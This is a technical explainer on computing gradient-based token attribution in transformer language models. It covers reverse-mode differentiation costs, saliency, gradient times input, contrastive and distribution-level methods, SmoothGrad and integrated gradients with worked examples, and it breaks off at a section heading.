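# Gradient-based attribution in language models and the difficulty of computing it on inference-only runtimes

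## What a gradient says about a language model's output

Gradient-based attribution is a way to explain a neural network's output. For a language model, it scores each token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of a word) by how much it contributed to a chosen output. The scores are calculated from derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent the token changed slightly. The same calculation can also score internal parts of the model. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model produced a wrong word, or whether it relied on an irrelevant part of the prompt.

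A backward pass computes exact derivatives by working through the network from output to input after the ordinary forward run. An inference-only runtime is built to run a trained model forward quickly and has no usable backward pass for the model as served. Examples include vLLM and SGLang, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* mentions as modern inference engines. Anyone who wants gradients from a model on such a runtime has to load the model into other software or estimate the derivatives from forward runs alone.

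Attribution to training data, which traces an output back to the documents a model learned from, is a separate problem with its own methods.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each with an integer index. The model stores an embedding matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Its first step is to replace each token of the prompt with the matching row, called the token's embedding. A prompt of T tokens becomes a T×d grid of real numbers. With 1,000 tokens and a width d of 8,192, which is ordinary for a large model, the grid has about 8.2 million numbers.

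Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on that grid. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as keeping a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. A layer has two blocks. For each position, the attention block computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block then treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Both blocks rescale their input first, a step called layer normalization. Only attention moves information between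 positions, so an early word can affect a prediction at the end of the prompt only through it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token w has logit z_w, the probability that w is the next token is p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v), where v ranges over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

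### Choosing a target

Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* informally describes attribution as finding which parts of the input mattered most for the output. In one of its examples, the prompt is "The capital of France is", and one would expect "France" to matter a great deal for the prediction "Paris".

Attribution starts with choosing a single number to explain, the target f. The target is a function of the T token embeddings x₁, …, x_T, each a vector of d numbers, and the task is to score each token. Ferrando and colleagues note that logits and probabilities are the common targets. People also use the log-probability of a token or the difference between two logits.

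The choice changes the answer. Take the logit of "Paris" as the target, and a word that raises the logits of all city names will get credit. Take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "London", and that word gets little or none, because its effects on the two cancel. The log-probability sits somewhere between these. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∇ log p_w = Σ_v p_v (∇z_w − ∇z_v),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore an average of logit-difference gradients, one for each rival token v, with the rival's probability as its weight. This has an awkward side effect. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, all the rivals together have a weight of 0.01, and the gradient is usually close to zero, however strongly "France" drives the logit. Logits don't have this particular problem.

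### Why the derivatives are taken at embeddings

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a token's identity can't change by a small amount. Token indices are discrete and their order is arbitrary, so index 5,000 might be "harbour" and index 5,001 a fragment of a Turkish word. Embeddings, however, are points in a continuous d-dimensional space, so one can move slightly from the embedding of "France" in any direction and the rest of the network will still return a logit. The shifted vector generally doesn't match any token's embedding, so the gradient describes the model's response to inputs that it never receives in normal use.

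The partial derivative of f with respect to entry k of token i's embedding is the limit, as h shrinks to zero, of the change in f divided by h when that entry alone grows by h. The gradient ∇f collects all T×d of these. It gives the best linear approximation to the target near the prompt: for a small change δ in the embeddings,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Each token gets its own slice of the gradient, a vector of d numbers. Turning that slice into one score takes a further decision, and the simplest attribution methods differ mainly in how they make it. The approximation also tends to get worse as δ grows, and deleting a word from a prompt is not a small change.

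### The chain rule, forward and backward

A network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. The chain rule combines these derivatives, working along the chain in either direction. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The function splits into the steps a = ln(x₁), b = x₁x₂, c = sin(x₂), and y = a + b − c.

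Working forward, one computes each value and its rate of change with respect to x₁. The logarithm a changes at rate 1/x₁ = 0.5, and the product b changes at rate x₂ = 5. The sine c does not depend on x₁, so its rate is 0. Therefore y changes at rate 0.5 + 5 − 0 = 5.5. This run gives only the derivative for x₁, so the derivative for x₂ requires a second run. In that run, the rates are 0 for a, 2 for b and cos(5) ≈ 0.284 for c, so y changes at rate 0 + 2 − 0.284 = 1.716.

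To go backward, one first computes the values, then works back from y to find how fast y changes as each intermediate quantity changes. This rate is 1 for a and b, and −1 for c because y subtracts c. The input x₁ affects y through both a and b, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is the sum over both routes, 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 5 = 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through b and c, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0.284 = 1.716.

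| Quantity | Value | Its rate of change with x₁ (forward run 1) | Its rate of change with x₂ (forward run 2) | Rate of change of y with it (one backward run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | **5.5** |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | **1.716** |
| a = ln(x₁) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b = x₁x₂ | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| c = sin(x₂) | −0.959 | 0 | 0.284 | −1 |
| y = a + b − c | 11.652 | **5.5** | **1.716** | 1 |

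The bold numbers match, as they must. They also match a direct check, in which raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises y from 11.652 to 11.707, an increase of 0.055, or 5.5 times the change in x₁.

The backward procedure is called reverse-mode differentiation, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a special case of it. The forward procedure needs one run for each input, so two inputs take two runs and 8.2 million inputs take 8.2 million. The backward procedure needs only one run in either case. In training, the backward pass computes derivatives with respect to the model's weights. Baydin and colleagues point out that the same pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the inputs, which attribution needs.

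### The cheap gradient principle

One backward run computes all n entries of a gradient without taking n times as much work as computing a single number. Baur and Strassen (1983) proved this in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* for rational functions, which are built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. However many inputs such a function has, computing it together with all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, or at most four times as many operations if additions and subtractions count as well.

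Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle and recounts that many people discovered the method independently. Seppo Linnainmaa had the idea in 1970 and wanted to use it to estimate rounding errors. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find an objective function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself.

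*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that bounds the work of computing a gradient for any program built from a fixed set of elementary operations, such as arithmetic, exponentials and square roots. It represents the program as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every later quantity that uses it directly. The backward sweep crosses each arrow once, and each crossing takes one local derivative, one multiplication and one addition. Each elementary operation has only a few arguments, so the number of arrows is at most a fixed multiple of the number of operations. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes at most C times as much work as computing the function, where C depends only on the set of elementary operations.

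For example, computing the product of n numbers takes n − 1 multiplications. Each partial derivative is the product of all the other numbers, so computing the n derivatives one by one takes on the order of n² multiplications. The backward sweep reuses partial products it has already computed, so it gets all n derivatives in a number of multiplications proportional to n.

Published values of the constant differ, partly because they count different operations. Gasnikov and colleagues warn against comparing Baur and Strassen's 3, which leaves out additions and multiplications by constants, with a constant for total arithmetic. For operation counts in general, Baydin and colleagues cite a bound of 6 and typical values of 2 to 3 from Griewank and Walther's 2008 monograph. They also timed a formula from thermodynamics. The reverse-mode gradient took about twice as long as the function from 8 variables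 to 50, while differencing nearby function values took almost 29 times as long as the function at 50 variables. The backward sweep needs extra memory, since it reuses values from the forward pass.

The principle holds for a single output number, and Griewank stresses that it has no counterpart for functions with many outputs. His example takes n inputs, reduces them to one number and multiplies that number by m constants. Evaluating it takes about n + m multiplications, but the table of derivatives has n×m entries, generally all different, so any method needs at least n×m steps to write them down. This is the practical reason for picking a single target. One backward pass gives the gradient of one logit, so explaining every logit in a vocabulary of 100,000 separately would take 100,000 passes. Explaining each word of a long answer separately takes one pass per word, though a single pass is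 enough to explain the sum of their log-probabilities.

### What a backward pass costs in a transformer

Matrix multiplications account for most of the work in a transformer, so we can estimate the computation in its backward pass more precisely than a general bound does. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and x is the incoming vector, and let g be the gradient of the target with respect to z. The backward pass uses g to compute the gradient with respect to the input, Wᵀg, which it passes to the layer below. Training also needs the gradient with respect to the weights, gxᵀ. Each of these products takes as many multiplications as Wx, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes in training, but only about one in attribution, which leaves the weights frozen and doesn't need gxᵀ.

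Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, wrote out the count for a standard transformer layer, because they wanted to schedule the two halves of the backward pass separately when training on many processors. Counting only matrix multiplications, for a batch of b sequences of length s and a model of width h, they give:

- forward pass: sbh(24h + 4s)
- gradient with respect to the input: sbh(24h + 8s)
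- gradient with respect to the weights: sbh(24h)

The input and weight gradients together take exactly twice as much compute as the forward pass. With h = 8,192 and s = 1,000, the input gradient takes 1.02 times as much compute as a forward pass. An attribution run needs only the forward pass and the input gradient, so it takes a little over two forward passes of compute, compared with three for a training step.

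The estimate of about one forward pass depends on the prompt being short compared with the width of the model. The terms in s come from attention, which multiplies activations by other activations. Neither factor is a frozen weight, so the backward pass has to compute a product for each factor even when nobody is training the model. At s = 6h, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 8,192, the input gradient takes as much compute as 1.5 forward passes, and the ratio approaches 2 as prompts get longer.

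This count is consistent with a compute figure for LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight gradients, which leaves about two of the three forward passes' worth of work. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results, LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

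## Saliency and gradient times input: token scores from one backward pass

The earliest rules for reducing a token's slice of the gradient to one score came from image classification.

### From pixels to words

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for one class. They started from a linear classifier, which gives an image I, written as a list of pixel values, the score w·I + b. The size of each weight in w shows how much the matching pixel matters. For a deep network, they approximated the score near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. They computed those derivatives with one backward pass and took their absolute values. A colour pixel has three, one each for red, green and blue, and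 they kept the largest. They called the result a saliency map.

They also tested whether the maps could be used to locate objects. They used the most salient 5% of pixels to start a segmentation of the image, drew a box around the largest segment, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object localization challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained the network only on image labels, not object positions. This is decent evidence that the gradients carry information about where the object is, but weaker evidence about what the classifier relies on. A classifier might recognize boats by the water around them, and an accurate map would then highlight the water and fail this test.

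*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the method to text by differentiating with respect to word embeddings. It used the absolute value of each derivative to measure how sensitive the decision was to that embedding dimension. A pixel has only three values, but a modern token embedding has thousands, and each is hard for a reader to interpret. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, most uses in language processing need to combine the dimensions into one score per word.

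### Norms and dot products

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i and gᵢ for the gradient of the target with respect to it. Three rules are common:

- L1 norm: ‖gᵢ‖₁ = Σₖ |gᵢₖ|
- L2 norm: ‖gᵢ‖₂ = √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²)
- gradient times input: gᵢ·xᵢ = Σₖ gᵢₖxᵢₖ

The two norms measure sensitivity. Moving the embedding a small distance ε in the direction that raises the target fastest increases the target by about ε‖gᵢ‖₂. If each entry can instead move separately by up to ε, the largest increase is about ε‖gᵢ‖₁. Neither norm has a sign, so a word that makes "Paris" more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely.

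Gradient times input estimates the effect of scaling the embedding down to zero. Putting δ = −xᵢ into the linear approximation gives

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ gᵢ·xᵢ.

A positive score means that, to first order, the token raises the target, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The score is also a directional derivative, the rate at which the target changes as the embedding moves along its own direction. Using the score to estimate the effect of setting the embedding to zero assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to zero, but a network is unlikely to stay linear over that distance. The zero vector is also a point in embedding space that generally matches no real token, so it can't be treated as a blank token.

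In this example with invented numbers, the prompt is "the dog was", the target is the logit of "barking", and the embeddings have two dimensions.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, 0.1) | (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| dog | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| was | (1, −2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

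Both norms rank "the" first and "dog" last, but gradient times input ranks "dog" first. "The" has the largest gradient, but its embedding is short and nearly perpendicular to that gradient, so shrinking the embedding to zero would hardly change the logit. The embedding of "was" points partly against its gradient, so removing it would raise the logit by an estimated 2.

The name "gradient times input" also covers an unsigned variant. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) multiply the matching entries and then take the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum. The example scores become 0.72 for "the", 2.24 for "dog" and 4.47 for "was", so "was" now ranks first. Anyone comparing published results has to check which version each paper used.

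### Contrasting one word with another

Simonyan and colleagues used class scores rather than softmax probabilities because, when they generated images to typify a class, an optimizer could raise the probability of the class just by lowering the scores of other classes. In a language model, the competing words are often of interest too. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that predicting a word involves its part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, and that a single explanation mixes up the evidence for all of them.

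Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore pick a rival word, which they call the foil, and differentiate the difference between the two outputs:

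gᵢ* = ∇(z_target − z_foil), taken with respect to xᵢ.

They then apply a norm or the dot product to gᵢ* as before. With "crying" as the foil, the explanation highlights "dog", and with "walking" it highlights "stop". The difference is one number, so a contrast still takes only one backward pass. For the dot product, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. This doesn't hold for norms, because two long gradients can be nearly equal, which makes their difference short.

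To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They wrote rules that mark the word responsible for the correct form (here "teenagers") and measured how highly each method ranked it, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. Across 12 types of sentence pair, contrastive scores generally matched the marked words better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. This fits the "barking" example, where the nearest token dominates the ordinary scores.

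However, the test compares the scores with the answer a grammarian would give, and the model may have reached the right form in some other way. Yin and Neubig also ran a user study and report that contrastive explanations made people significantly better at predicting which of two words the model would choose.

When one alternative token has most of the remaining probability, the gradient of the log-probability behaves much like a contrast with that token. The gradient shrinks when the model is confident, but it shrinks by the same factor for all prompt tokens, so their ranking doesn't change.

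*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) also uses a contrast, but between whole answers. Its target is the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. It scores tokens with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path, and adds up each token's entries, which keeps the sign that a norm would lose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness, removing the tokens with the most negative scores raised the model's preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores lowered it. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

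### Explaining the whole distribution

Sometimes no single word is the right target for attribution. A translation model may have five good ways to begin a phrase, and attributing the logit of only one of them leaves out part of the prediction. Liu and colleagues designed their method for such cases.

They start from the final hidden state y, the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix W to get its logits. The Jacobian J_t is the d×d table of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. Filling in the whole table would take d backward passes. Instead they choose one direction v in the space of hidden states, hold it constant, and score each token by ‖vᵀJ_t‖₂. A single backward pass from the number v·y yields this score for every token. Their three methods differ only in v:

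- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of W that belongs to a chosen word. Then v·y is that word's logit, and the score is the ordinary L2 saliency.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small move of y changes the predicted distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

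Fisher Scope measures change in the predicted distribution using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence between the original distribution and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore use the second-order term. For a small move δ of the hidden state, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. F can be computed after the forward pass, and its leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small move changes the distribution most. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

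They tested the scores by token ablation on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets: LAMBADA, which has stories whose last word a reader can guess only from the full passage, and IWSLT2017, which has German talks with English translations. For each method, they zeroed the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, and combined the three drops into one score. The table shows results for the larger model of each of three families, and more negative scores are better.

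| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −0.61 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.50 | **−1.34** |
| Gradient times input (unsigned) | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.39 | −1.11 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 | −1.34 | −1.01 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
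| Temperature Scope | **−1.17** | −0.76 | **−1.55** | **−1.20** | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | **−1.17** | **−0.80** | −1.41 | −1.15 | **−1.81** | −1.20 |

Across the six models and two datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT. In all 10 wins, the best Scope was Fisher or Temperature, even though neither uses the correct word and the test measures that word's log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most.

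The margins in the 10 wins are small, however, with mean differences from 0.029 to 0.162. Every gradient method beats random choice by far more. Liu and colleagues also chose the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods using the same results they then tested, which makes a win for the Scopes more likely. When they replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 comparisons, but on Gemma-3 1B the gradient methods all scored within about 0.02 of each other. The gradient-times-input baseline was the unsigned variant, so we can't tell from this experiment how the signed dot product would have done.

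On one example, the backward pass added only 0.027 seconds to a forward pass of 0.069 seconds on a workstation GPU. The backward pass took less time than its operation count without weight gradients would suggest, probably because fixed overheads account for much of the time with a short prompt and a small model.

### Answers of many tokens

An answer usually has more than one token. Running the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, called teacher forcing, gives the log-probability of every answer token in a single forward pass. The software can then run a backward pass for each answer token or a single backward pass for the sum of their log-probabilities.

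For gradient times input, the single pass gives exactly the sum of the separate scores, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Gradient norms don't add this way. If a prompt token makes one answer token more likely and another less likely, the two gradients can cancel in the sum, making the prompt token look unimportant. A sum also gives little weight to answer tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, since their gradients nearly vanish.

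Google's Sequence Salience, a tool for debugging prompts, computes token scores in a single backward pass (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024, *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*). The user selects part of the model's answer, and the tool computes L2 norms or gradient times input for the summed loss over that selection. It then adds up the token scores within each word, sentence or paragraph. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommends quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The heatmap highlights a line from a worked example in the prompt, about onion soup for a person who dislikes onions. The developer then notices that the next line wrongly recommends the soup. The scores helped the developer find this error, but they didn't prove that the highlighted line caused the quiche recommendation.

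Gradient times input also takes little enough compute to make large surveys practical. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 239 language models and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with the summed log-probability of each answer option as the target. It compressed the scores into one vector per model and used the vectors to predict, with 86.7% accuracy, whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. The scores therefore contain information specific to each model, though this doesn't show that they describe the model's reasoning faithfully.

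Both ways of handling a long answer miss the prompt's indirect influence through earlier generated tokens. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes of 4 eggs and eats 2. The model writes that 3 × 4 = 12 and then that 12 − 2 = 10. Under teacher forcing, the "12" is a fixed input when the model predicts "10". The "3" and the "4" mattered because they led the model to write "12", but no derivative passes through the choice of a discrete token, so the backward pass from "10" finds only the prompt's direct influence.

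Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a repair called CAGE. They score every generated token against all earlier tokens, including the generated ones, with any attribution method. They set negative scores to zero and divide each token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, which one can read as a graph with arrows from earlier tokens to later ones. The total influence along all paths is

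Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. The series ends because arrows only point forward. In the egg example, suppose "12" draws 0.5 from "3" and 0.5 from "4", while "10" draws 0.6 from "12" and 0.4 from "2". Then "3" and "4" each get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for their influence on "10", and "2" gets 0.4. Without the chaining, "3" and "4" would get nothing.

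Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with plain summing on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used five underlying attribution methods and scored whole sentences. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average and 134% at most. On the arithmetic problems and two other datasets, they also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in every deletion comparison, with average gains of 11% to 16%, although some margins were as small as 0.001.

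The coverage gains came mostly from methods that delete or replace text. Only two of the five underlying methods use gradients (integrated gradients, alone or multiplied by attention weights), and their average gain works out to about 6%. All three losses also occurred with these two methods. Walker and Ewetz did not test plain saliency or gradient times input.

CAGE also discards negative scores, so a token that makes an output less likely disappears from the graph. In the CAGE experiments, keeping negative and unnormalized scores made the totals grow very large or flip sign along the paths. CAGE needs more compute as well, because it requires a separate row of scores for each generated token. With gradients, a 500-token answer takes 500 backward passes instead of the one needed for a summed target.

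### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient describes the target at one exact point, and it can change a lot nearby. Take f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x). Its value never strays more than 0.001 from x, yet its slope swings between 0 and 2 over tiny distances. Someone who reads the slope at one point learns little about the overall trend, which has a slope of 1. Saliency maps of images often look speckled, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) names local fluctuation of this kind as one of two problems that SmoothGrad was meant to solve. (The other is saturation, where an important feature has a small local derivative.)

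*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² in every dimension.

M is the map that the underlying method produces. If M is the raw gradient, the average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the target. In the example above, 50 samples with σ = 0.01 give an average slope that is typically within about 0.1 of 1. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Each sample needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 samples take 50 times as much computation as plain saliency.

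Averaging the gradients across samples before taking the norm lets fluctuations cancel. Averaging the norms instead leaves a noise floor that more samples don't remove, because taking the norm discards the sign. For example, derivatives of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

More noise gives a smoother map, but of a wider neighbourhood. For images, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the recommended σ as 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that every noisy image should stay within the valid range of pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that samples outside this range introduce noise of their own. It measures this effect by the probability that a sample falls outside the range, which it puts as high as 12.62%.

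Token embeddings have no such range, so the 10% to 20% rule has no direct counterpart. The only valid inputs are the rows of the embedding matrix, so practically every noisy copy of a prompt is invalid. *SmoothGrad* supports its method for images largely by the visual coherence of the maps, and a list of token scores can't be checked that way.

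## Integrated gradients: averaging along a path from a baseline

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a small neighbourhood of the input, which doesn't help if the target is flat throughout that neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 without it. This is saturation. A sentiment classifier can behave the same way. Once "superb" has pushed the score for "positive" close to its maximum, a small change to the embedding of "superb" makes almost no difference. The softmax inside attention can saturate too.

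Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, an input that represents missing information, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the output.

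### The integral and its sum

For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model, the entries of all the token embeddings move together, and a token's score is the sum over its d entries. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

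With a zero baseline and m = 1, the only point is the prompt itself, and the formula reduces to gradient times input.

The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the target along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′).

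Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores sum to approximately the output itself. They had outputs between 0 and 1 in mind, such as probabilities. Logits have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a logit target, it is safer to read the scores as shares of the logit's change from its baseline value.

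### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that separates errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the effects of unnatural inputs. The table lists their axioms with an example of what each one excludes.

| Axiom | Requirement | Excludes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a non-zero score | Plain gradients and gradient times input, which fail under saturation |
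| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A variable that the function doesn't depend on gets zero | Sharing credit equally among all tokens |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace derivatives with other rules in the backward pass |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times those for f₂ | Gradient norms |
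| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient times input |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable variables with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline get equal scores | Paths other than the straight line |

Because of linearity, contrastive IG scores with a fixed baseline are the target's scores minus the foil's, as with gradient times input.

Some axioms exclude few attribution methods on their own. For example, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad also satisfies implementation invariance. Requiring several axioms at once excludes many more methods. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Eric Friedman's 2004 proof that only methods that integrate gradients along paths always satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight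 line is the only single path that also respects symmetry.

The restriction to a single path matters because averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the results over every order. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller variable, so IG gives it the full score of 1. Shapley–Shubik gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

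### Five steps on a product

Take f(x, y) = x·y, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The target rises from 0 to 6, and neither variable could have raised it alone. The derivative with respect to x is y, and the derivative with respect to y is x. With m = 5:

| α | Point | ∂f/∂x | ∂f/∂y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | (0.8, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | (1.2, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
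| 0.8 | (1.6, 2.4) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | (2.0, 3.0) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The scores are 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 for x and 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 for y. They sum to 7.2 instead of 6, so the completeness gap is 1.2, or 20%. The exact integrals give 3 for each. For this function the gap is 6/m, so it falls to 5% of the true total at 20 steps and 1% at 100. Gradient times input, the case m = 1, gives 6 for each, which sums to twice the true total.

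Where the points lie also matters. Starting at α = 0 and stopping at 0.8 gives a total of 4.8, which is too low by the same 1.2, while taking the middle of each interval happens to give exactly 6. For sums that use the left end of each interval, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error,

½ Σᵢ |q′(αᵢ)| (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)²,

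where q is the function under the integral. In the example, the two integrands add up to q = 12α, and the bound is ½ × 5 × 12 × 0.2² = 1.2, matching the actual gap. The error is therefore large where the gradient changes quickly, and the paper's method places its points to make the bound as small as possible.

### Choosing the number of steps

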